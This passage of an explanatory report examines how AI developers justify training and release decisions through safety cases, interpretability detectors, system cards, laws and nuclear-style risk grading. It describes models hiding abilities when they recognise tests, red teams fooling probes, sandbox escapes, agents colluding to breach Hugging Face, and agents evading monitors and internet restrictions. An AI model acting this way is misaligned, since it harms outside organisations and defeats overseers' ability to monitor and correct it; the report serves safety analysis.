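Nanda suggested that interpretability might be good for generating unexpected explanations of strange behaviour, which researchers could then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases of this kind. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They report that in each case an AI system could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Tools that examine a model's internals might still help researchers choose among many plausible guesses, but they found no sign of this in their prediction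 experiment.

### Training against the detector

A detector also becomes less useful once developers use it to shape the model. Amodei compares interpretability to the test set that researchers keep back to check what a model has learned. He thinks developers should be very reluctant to train a production model directly on what interpretability tools report, because the model could learn merely to pass the tools' checks. He also warns against consulting the tools too often during a training run, since each adjustment passes a little information about the test into training.

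Retraining until a model passes a detector can select a flawed model that the detector misses, even if the developer never trains on the detector's output. Suppose the detector misses one flawed model in five, and the developer's training method always produces flawed models. If the developer retrains after every alarm and the misses are independent, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of the first ten models will pass.

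The auditing experiments mostly avoided training models directly against internal tools. Taylor and colleagues prohibited their red team from doing so because earlier work had shown that such training can hide a model's activity from detectors, but the red team still misled the probes with double negatives. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess in conversation, without targeting the internal tools. When this training was more thorough, the tools did worse on average than conversation alone. So a developer may weaken a detector even by training only on behaviour.

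This makes it hard to act on what a detector finds. A developer that discovers a deceptive tendency will want to remove it and then run the detector again. Reserving some internal tests for the final decision would help, as long as the developer does not keep retraining until the model passes those too.

### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

In 2024 Anthropic described what a safety case built on interpretability might look like. It was one of three sketches for models that might be capable of sabotage, including hiding their abilities from testers. All the evidence in it is hypothetical, and the company thought that none of the three fully succeeded. The developer would proceed roughly as follows:

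1. Use sparse autoencoders, or a similar method, to identify features in every layer of the model, and pick out those connected with deception or harmful plans. A weaker model that developers trust helps to label them.
2. Monitor these features while people use the model. The most worrying ones end the session, and if they activate more than a handful of times, the developer returns to a weaker model.
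3. Change the features connected with truth so that the model believes it is in unmonitored use, and check whether it behaves differently or shows new abilities.
4. Never use the features in training.
5. Test the method on models with planted flaws, and catch every one.

Several of these steps depend on assumptions that later evidence has not supported.

| What the argument needs | Evidence so far |
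|---|---|
| The developer has found the features that matter | Amodei reported about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and thought even a small one might have a billion or more concepts |
| Worrying features rarely activate in harmless use | Anthropic expected a feature for harmful intent to activate when a model writes about a fictional villain, and double negatives set off the probes in Taylor and colleagues' game |
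| Developers can find and change what the model takes to be true | Shah and colleagues describe mixed results from research on whether models represent truth in a consistent way |
| Planted flaws resemble natural ones | Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic planting often made flaws harder to detect |
| Investigators catch every planted flaw | The blue team missed one of two sandbagging models, and the best tool in AuditBench missed 42% of the time |
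| Developers do not train on the features | A developer can choose to comply, though Anthropic warned that this might be costly |

None of these experiments followed Anthropic's whole procedure, so they do not show that the procedure would fail. The missing features look like the hardest problem. Anthropic suggested estimating how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, then learning features from enough data to include any backdoor of that size. It acknowledged that this might require an impractical number of features. Another worry was that a model's internal representations might change over a long conversation until the features no longer described its reasoning.

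Anthropic expected a real safety case to combine several approaches. For example, monitoring features could strengthen an argument based on controls, because a monitor with access to the model's internal activity has more information than one that reads only its answers. The developer would then need to show only that the combined monitor catches enough harmful behaviour, which is much easier than showing that the developer has found every dangerous feature.

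### Internal evidence in system cards

According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate whether a model recognized tests without saying so and whether it was reasoning about its grader, and reported the results in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. Researchers have no independent way to check these results, and Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic hedges most of these examples in the cards.

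The internal evidence did not stop Anthropic from releasing Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the evidence influenced smaller decisions, such as which further tests to run.

Interpretability could realistically help a developer correct the weight it gives to other evidence, since tests that a model passed may reveal little if the model recognized them as tests. Suppose a model passes 100,000 tests and mentions being tested in 20% of them, but a probe suggests that it recognized 80%. If only the unrecognized tests count, using the probe's figure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 4 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. The probe could be wrong, but a developer that ignored it would be assuming that the model mentions every test it recognizes.

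## What do developers' deployment decisions rest on now?

When a leading developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a long report on what its staff tested and why they decided to release the model. Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, is fairly representative of current practice. It combines test results, comparisons with earlier models, safeguards and expert judgement, and none of its main conclusions depends on a proof.

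### The argument for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, and the company checks whether each new model has them. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied heavily on comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model until then. It offers Mythos 5.1 only to approved organizations and provides the same model to everyone else, with stricter safeguards, as Fable 5.1. The table gives the main judgements in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

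| Danger | Judgement | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Threshold reached | Anthropic added the biological safeguards it uses on Fable 5.1 |
| Help with making novel ones (CB-2) | Not reached | Results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1 |
| Speeding up AI research | Not reached | Internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI |
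| Cyberattacks | No sign of novel offensive abilities | Internal tests, on which it did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 |
| Catastrophe from misalignment | Risk "low" | A separate report from August 2026 |

Anthropic relied on a comparison with Mythos 5.1 to conclude that Opus 5.5 cannot help design a novel weapon. Its staff found that Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that they had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. They had held their verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic had also relied on comparison in July, when it argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5).

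Comparing a new model with the previous one is reasonable when little has changed, but small changes add up. If each of five releases were 15% better than the last at some dangerous skill, the fifth would be about twice as good as the original model, though no single step would have looked large. Boeing made a similar mistake when it kept an old analysis of the 737's sensors after adding MCAS.

For cyberattacks, the case for deployment depends more on safeguards than on the model being unable to help. Classifiers send most cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Opus 5.5's own refusals would not have been enough, because when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic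 temporarily set the classifiers to block more than they need to, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though how much that result shows depends on how hard its staff searched.

The broadest evidence on Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour was an automated audit of about 2,000 simulated scenarios. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that attempts to get past limits Anthropic had set fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and that the remaining attempts were minor and reported by the model itself. Anthropic had widened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that the tests still have limitations.

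### What "low" rests on

For the risk of misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where it defends the "low" rating with eight claims. Four of them are:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
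- If a model did have it, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic's staff have thought sufficiently about how harm could come about.

Anthropic bases its judgment of "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It judges that none of these alone supports anything stronger than "unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

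The meaning of "very unlikely" can determine whether a risk estimate exceeds a limit. As an invented example, suppose it means 2%, the chance of strong covert capabilities is 20%, and safeguards fail 40% of the time. If a catastrophe needs all three and they are independent, its probability is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.16%, which is above the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the probability is 0.08%, which is below that limit.

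Independence is doubtful. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and a model that did so could hide both its abilities and its misalignment. If a misaligned model had an 80% chance of also having strong covert capabilities, the probability in the first example would rise from 0.16% to 0.64%.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents in which its models had breached outside organizations during tests. The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A capable model may well find mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval should count for little, because the assessment is about whether it can be trusted.

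### What outside evaluators could see

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, provided an outside check on Opus 5.5, using five tasks and ten business days of access to the model (METR, 2026). It examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify that the model was below any particular threshold or assess alignment, so its work bears on only one row of the table. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

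The terms vary between evaluations. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In March, under a more useful arrangement, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted argument that sabotage by Opus 4.6 was a limited risk, and METR (2026) published a review. An evaluator who can read the whole argument can look for missing steps. The FAA's staff failed to do this with MCAS after they delegated the review to Boeing.

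### Who has to show what?

Anthropic released a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. As before, it sells the same model with stricter safeguards to everyone, and it cites those safeguards in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) as the reason it can do so.

One test put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it again rated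 the risk as low.

Anthropic's judgement on AI research was more controversial. It decided that using Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its progress; doubling would have crossed a threshold. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate METR had published a few days earlier. METR put the speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of 100 repeat calculations gave 2 or more. The estimate was for a newer internal model, which thezvi considers close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

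Nobody had shown a doubling on these figures, but Anthropic could not rule one out, so the release depended on who had the burden of proof. If a threshold is meant to give warning, a chance of roughly one in three seems enough to treat it as crossed. According to thezvi, Anthropic announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

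A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold from models that could "significantly help threat actors" with novel weapons to models that could substitute for scarce human experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic's system card should not have called the change a clarification. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns more, but an aircraft manufacturer cannot change the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, so being "below the limit" means more in aviation.

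### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. It began the release two days later. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that it could limit who used the dangerous abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, and the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests.

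Finding a dangerous ability therefore did not block the release, but OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked such abilities, so its case depended on refusals, monitoring and access controls. Some of the evidence for these safeguards was mixed, since OpenAI's own tests suggested that models of Astra's class could evade some monitors when told to try.

Informal evidence led OpenAI to shelve its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Confirmed failures like these can be enough to withhold a model, but a clean result would have been much weaker grounds for releasing it.

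A decision like this depends on someone thinking to run the right test and on the company being willing to give up the revenue. Because the tests were internal, outsiders cannot tell how close the company came to deciding otherwise.

### A failed assumption

Evaluators usually test whether a model can hack by letting it try in a closed environment, assuming that nothing it does there can affect anyone outside. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, which helped investigate, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

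Like OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have disclosed that models breached outside organizations from test environments that should have been sealed off, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

The assumption was about the test environment, so the evaluation scores could not have shown it was false. To catch the error, someone would have had to treat "the agents cannot get out" as a claim needing its own evidence, for example by having a separate team try to get out first. The seL4 project's list of assumptions serves this purpose for its kernel. The incident also happened before any release, so a safety argument that began with the deployment decision would have come too late.

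### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. The same month it paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

A safety case for training would differ from one for release because, during training, the people at risk are mainly outsiders whom the model might reach, and the most likely adversary is the model itself. The developer would have to argue that the model cannot escape its training environment, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff could stop the run in time.

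The hardest part is probably that the model keeps changing. During o3's capabilities training, its tendency to follow its grader grew, so evidence from an early version might not hold for a later one. A developer would have to state how much further training its safety case covers and what would invalidate it sooner. If the developer reassesses its model every two weeks and needs three days to act on a warning, the safety case must cover 17 days of further training.

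Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, in a worked example about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The challenges they list to their argument include growth in the agent's capabilities while a claim is still in force and the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it.

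Anthropic has also begun to make safety decisions before training. On 30 November 2026 it postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next models, from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. He wanted better protection for the models' weights and higher alignment standards first, and may extend the delay if progress is too slow. Anthropic will also wait at least two weeks between finishing a model and using it to help train the next one, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*. Neither decision required a formal argument that training would be dangerous.

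### Objections from safety engineers

Specialists in safety cases from other industries think that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that engineers in established industries start a safety case when they start the design, and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. In most proposals for frontier AI, developers would start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers could not find a problem. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, rather than because it got through testing without crashing.

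This is a fair criticism of system cards, but AI developers would struggle to meet the aviation standard, because nobody can trace a model's honesty to a particular choice in training. They can come closer to the standard for a model's knowledge than for its motives. Feakins and colleagues suggest limiting a model's knowledge of weapons by changing how it is trained, and a developer could record such a decision and test its effect.

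They also find gaps in how AI researchers construct arguments. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the results would establish it. This gap matters, since a model may fail a hacking test because its testers used poor prompts or too little computing power.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose Clymer and colleagues' plan for independent experts to write risk cases alongside safety cases. The inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a second document written by critics would fail for AI, where independent criticism is scarce.

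OpenAI's training proposal would address part of their complaint, since developers would make the argument earlier, during development. They might still object to separate cases for training and release. They criticize the similar idea of a "pretraining safety case" because a decision in one stage affects the risks in another.

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published an argument that a model too poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation could not do serious harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). A detailed outside review led by Barrett found that the evidence only weakly supported the claims. Inability is supposed to be the easiest kind of safety argument to make, and it becomes unavailable as models improve.

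Barrett and colleagues also worry that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system. Companies release models under time pressure, and AI tools can now write coherent documents that no person has thought through. The researchers propose that whoever approves a system write a personal statement that shows they can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it and challenge it, and that lists what they do not understand. They have not yet tested whether these statements reveal how much a decision-maker understands. A company that builds on someone else's model has a more basic problem, because frontier developers do not supply safety cases for the models they sell.

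### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case, and developers can meet the requirement with tests and judgement.

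California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of those risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act sets no maximum risk, so each developer chooses its own thresholds and may revise them if it publishes its reasons. The dispute over Anthropic's thresholds could therefore have legal consequences, but the state would not settle it by setting a threshold itself.

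New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on large developers, including reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these three laws requires a proof, a worst-case guarantee or evidence from inside the model.

The Californian and European rules have nevertheless changed what developers write down. In May, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices meet them. The framework covers the models OpenAI releases and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. The Hugging Face attack suggests that internal use needs at least as much attention as release.

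These laws mostly require developers to assess and disclose, whereas an airliner's manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before the plane can carry passengers. Governments can still intervene in other ways, as the US did in June 2026 when it restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

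## How could the required rigor be matched to the stakes?

Current laws on frontier models mostly let each developer decide how much evidence is needed for a given danger. In older industries, regulators and standards bodies grade hazards in advance and ask for more evidence at higher grades. Aviation's software levels work this way, as do schemes in process control, British workplace law and nuclear power.

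### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when a vessel overheats. Engineers give each safety function one of four "safety integrity levels", depending on how much risk it has to remove. Each level has a range of permitted failure rates, listed in a glossary by the software company itemis. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how long a failure-free record must be to show, with 95% confidence, that a function's failure rate is below the maximum for its level.

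| Level | Permitted failures per demand, if it rarely acts | Clean demands needed | Permitted failures per hour, if it runs continuously | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
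| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The record lengths follow the rule of three. For a continuous function at level 4, one unit would have to run for about 34,000 years.

For software, IEC 61508 does not require this evidence but recommends development methods for each level, much as DO-178C does. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, since the software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it carries out. They know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately shown that its software meets that requirement.

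Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, explains how engineers can misdirect their effort when nobody estimates how often software fails. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part can cause the same accident alone. The mechanical part fails once in 100 uses and the third part once in 100,000. Engineers who assume the program practically never fails will work on the third part. But if the program also fails once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, the program and its backup fail together once in 10,000 uses, so they are ten times as likely as the third part to cause the accident. An AI developer who treats a monitor's misses as negligible could make the same mistake. Ashmore thinks even an estimate within a factor of ten would improve such decisions.

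### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the same thing. The leading case, from 1949, concerned a mine owner who could have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

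*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for a more rigorous argument when the initial risk is greater. It gives two extreme examples of weighing a precaution's cost against the risk. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. There is no formula for the cases in between. HSE does not accept inability to pay as a reason for omitting a precaution.

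Weighing costs against benefits can give a worrying answer for unlikely disasters. Suppose an accident at a plant would kill 1,000 people, and a £10 million precaution would cut the probability of the accident this year from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. On average the precaution saves 0.09 lives. If each life counts as £2 million, the benefit is £180,000, and the owner could plausibly argue that the cost, about 56 times the benefit, is grossly disproportionate.

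Nuclear regulators therefore also use limits. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats the risk of an accident killing 100 or more people as unacceptable if it is above 1 in 100,000 a year. Below 1 in 10 million, inspectors turn their attention elsewhere. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Without the precaution, the risk from the plant in the example is ten times the upper limit, so ONR would regard it as unacceptable however the costs compared.

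### Nuclear targets

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal for people living within a mile of a reactor. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. It set a similar goal for cancer deaths within ten miles.

Calculating such risks requires modeling how an accident would affect people downwind of the reactor, so engineers usually work with targets that are easier to estimate. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the targets are less than 1 chance in 10,000 a year of core damage and less than 1 in 100,000 a year of a large early release of radioactive material. Engineers estimate these rates largely from models of how equipment fails, because meltdowns are too rare to measure the rates directly.

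Advisers to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict" risk and called for extra margins. The agency's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, also records that the Commission did not want its safety goals to be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

A regulator could set AI targets the same way, starting from a tolerable number of deaths and deriving limits on events that are easier to observe, such as a model getting past its monitor. Engineers can trace how a failed pump leads to a damaged reactor core, but nobody yet knows how many undetected rule violations there would be for each AI catastrophe, so the derived limits would depend heavily on guesses.

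### Capability thresholds as grades

Frontier AI developers grade models by what they can do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "high" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "critical" level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. Anthropic similarly distinguishes models that could help with known chemical and biological weapons from those that could help with novel ones.

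As with integrity levels, a higher grade requires stricter measures. But neither company sets a tolerable failure rate for its grades, so a developer can meet the requirement for safeguards even if no one has decided how often they may fail.

Clymer and colleagues recommend tolerating a lower probability for worse outcomes, and by far the lowest for humanity losing control altogether. They expect developers to rely on their four kinds of safety argument in turn as models become more powerful: inability, control, trustworthiness, and finally deference to AI advisers.

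A capability threshold marks the point at which the developer can no longer use the inability argument and needs one of the others. For example, Clymer and colleagues describe a rule that a developer must secure a model's weights if the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. The rule assumes that the model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if its weights are secure and its actions are well monitored.

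"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates 16 arguments that an AI system is safe. The criteria are how soon developers could use each argument, how strong it could be and whether it would still work for much more capable systems. None gets full marks on all three. Tests of dangerous capabilities can be strong evidence now if the model falls well short of those capabilities, but they rate poorly for future systems because a model able to do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some of them.

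*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that control, trustworthiness and deference arguments lack well-established methods, and predicts that developers will need these arguments when the stakes are higher. A grading scheme would therefore require the most evidence in the cases where developers currently have the least.

### From tolerable harm to a number of tests

Numbers make it easier to see where that shortage begins. Suppose people will use a system N times a year and can tolerate F failures of a given kind a year. The tolerable probability of failure on each use is

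p = F / N.

By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3/p, or 3N/F, tests without a failure to show that the system meets this limit. This number differs greatly across three invented deployments.

| System and failure | Uses a year | Tolerable failures a year | Tolerable probability per use | Clean tests needed | The same amount of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a misleading answer | 100 million replies | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 1 day |
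| Coding agent destroys a customer's data | 10 million tasks | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 years |
| Agent running infrastructure causes a catastrophe | 1 billion actions | 0.01 | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 300 years |

The last column is always 3/F years because N cancels out. To show that a catastrophe happens less than once a century, the developer must test the equivalent of three centuries of use, whether the system acts a thousand times a year or a billion.

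The chatbot's developer can do this for $300,000 if a person checks each reply for a dollar. The developer can tolerate some failures in testing, since ten failures in 1.7 million tests support the same limit. At a dollar a task, the coding agent's tests would cost $30 million. A large company could afford that once, but it would have to find 30 million realistic tasks and repeat the tests for each new model. The infrastructure agent's tests would cost $300 billion.

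Testing takes a long time mainly because every output has to be checked. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm at 320 cases a second on each processor core, and most of that time went on comparing the output with a formal specification. At that speed, a 32-core computer would finish 300 billion tests in about 11 months. A program can do this checking because the specification defines the right answer for every input, but nobody has written such a specification for the actions of a general-purpose agent.

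An AI judge might check each action for a tenth of a cent, which would reduce the cost to $300 million. However, Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the statistics require testers to detect every failure. The developer could make up for a judge that missed one failure in ten at random by running about 11% more tests, but if the judge never recognized some kind of catastrophe, the tests would never reveal it, however often it occurred.

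The tests must also still match real use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a counterpart to the trigger phrase in software for critical applications. A particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, and it stops doing its critical job. A client whose equipment will occasionally send that combination can't learn of the problem from the service record.

The table also covers only deployments without an adversary. A single user who finds a jailbreak and sends 1,001 messages can use up the chatbot's yearly allowance. If the harm comes mainly from attackers, the developer needs to estimate how many there are and how much harm each could do before someone stops them.

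### When errors can be corrected

How many failures are tolerable depends on the consequences of each one. Christiano calls a setting "low-stakes" if no small number of the system's decisions matters much, so only its average behaviour over a longer period counts. The developer can then keep checking a sample of decisions and retrain the system when it does badly. Little harm accumulates before the correction, so average-case evidence is enough. The same model may be in a low-stakes setting when it drafts emails but not when it can transfer a company's money.

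Being able to repair damage can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the coding agent's customers keep backups, and staff can restore the data after 99 of every 100 destructive mistakes. Then 100 such mistakes a year are tolerable instead of one, and the developer needs 300,000 clean tests instead of 30 million. The developer must also show that restoring the data works 99% of the time, which by the rule of three takes about 300 rehearsals without a failure.

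This saving depends on the backups surviving the agent's mistakes. Suppose a safeguard for the infrastructure agent misses one dangerous action in 10,000. If its misses are independent of the agent's failures, the agent itself can fail as often as once in 10 million actions, and 30 million clean tests would be enough. But if one agent failure in 100 also disables the safeguard, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in a billion, which is 100 times the limit. An agent that could deliberately stop people from correcting it would no longer be in a low-stakes setting.

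### The cost of not deploying

Waiting for more evidence can cause harm, as it does when an effective drug is approved late. Some of Britain's early nuclear waste stores are an extreme case. They are decaying, and although removing the waste temporarily raises the risk, leaving it there is worse in the long run. The nuclear regulator, ONR, may therefore allow work that exceeds its usual risk targets, though not its legal limits, case by case. It may also accept simpler safety measures that workers can install quickly.

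A developer could argue similarly that hospitals or software defenders need a model soon. The argument is good if delay harms the people who would bear the risk and the developer has evidence for the benefit as well as the danger. The argument that competitors will release their models anyway is much weaker, because every developer can make it about every model. The developer's lost revenue should also carry little weight, because most of the risk falls on other people.

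### How grading can go wrong

The grade depends on someone judging severity correctly before any accidents have happened. Boeing's mistaken rating of MCAS shows how one wrong estimate can lead people to skip the analysis that would have exposed the error. A partial remedy is to grade each danger as if safeguards and human responses would fail, and to count them only when there is evidence that they work. ONR tells inspectors that they may concentrate on the hazard itself when the hazard is high or the risk is poorly understood.

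A product can also belong in several grades. The chatbot is allowed 1,000 misleading answers a year, but suppose people would tolerate its enabling a mass-casualty weapon only once in 1,000 years. That second limit is 1 in 100 billion replies, as strict as the infrastructure agent's. A developer should therefore grade each kind of failure separately, because a single grade based on everyday failures would be too lax for the worst one.

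Another problem is that risks add up across developers. If 100 developers each meet a limit of one catastrophe a century, the world can expect about one a year. The NRC's advisers supported a principle that no single issue should use up more than about 10% of any target. An AI regulator would need a similar way to divide the total allowable risk among developers, which no individual developer can do.

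Developers also gain from a low grade. If the coding agent's developer persuaded people to tolerate ten destroyed databases a year instead of one, it would save $27 million in testing at a dollar a task. Even honest staff who want to release a model will find the reasons for a lower grade easier to see. AI companies currently write and revise their own thresholds. British nuclear operators may also choose their own risk measures, but inspectors judge the result against ONR's. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators turn the more settled arguments into fixed rules and let outside auditors monitor a deployed system and revoke its approval.

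### When nobody can meet the top grade

For accidents that would release large amounts of radioactive material, ONR's draft expects operators to show "practical elimination", meaning that the accident is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. To show that it is extremely unlikely, they need both probability estimates and reasoning from the design. An AI developer could sometimes make an accident physically impossible by removing the hazard, for example by giving an agent no connection to the equipment it could misuse. For a general-purpose model that needs broad access to be useful, the developer may be unable to show that an accident is either impossible or extremely unlikely.

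Withholding the system is the developer's best choice when the harm would be irreversible, an adversary could cause it, and no safeguard has been shown to hold. People then lose the benefits the system would have brought them. Withholding it protects outsiders only if the developer also limits its own use of the system, since several of the incidents in 2026 happened before any release.

Restricting access can reduce the testing required. If the infrastructure agent took a million actions a year instead of a billion, the required tests would fall from 300 billion to 300 million. Admitting only known customers also removes many potential attackers and makes the remaining users easier to monitor. But restricting access does little about a danger that comes from the model itself.

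A developer can release a system in stages, using a clean record with a few users to justify admitting more. Suppose a coding agent's developer has a record of n clean tasks. By the rule of three, it can allow n/3 tasks over the next year while keeping the expected number of losses to at most one. If those tasks are also clean, the record grows by a third. A developer that expanded continuously at this rate, starting from 1% of its planned use, would need about 14 years to reach 100%. If staff could repair 99% of the losses, so that 100 a year were tolerable, the same expansion would take about seven weeks. Staged release therefore works well when the stakes are low, but badly when even one failure is unacceptable. It would also fail to catch a model that behaved well until it had wide access.

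Finally, the developer can release the system on weaker evidence and say so. Suppose the infrastructure agent completes 3 billion clean tests. These rule out a rate above about one catastrophe a year, but the limit is one a century, so expert judgement has to cover the remaining factor of 100. If the safety case states this, outsiders can ask what the judgement is based on. The safety case should also give a date or a finding that would end the permission. ONR warns its inspectors not to accept extra risk merely because it will be brief, and warns them about operators who keep extending the period. A public authority should decide whether to accept the gap in evidence, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never used the agent.
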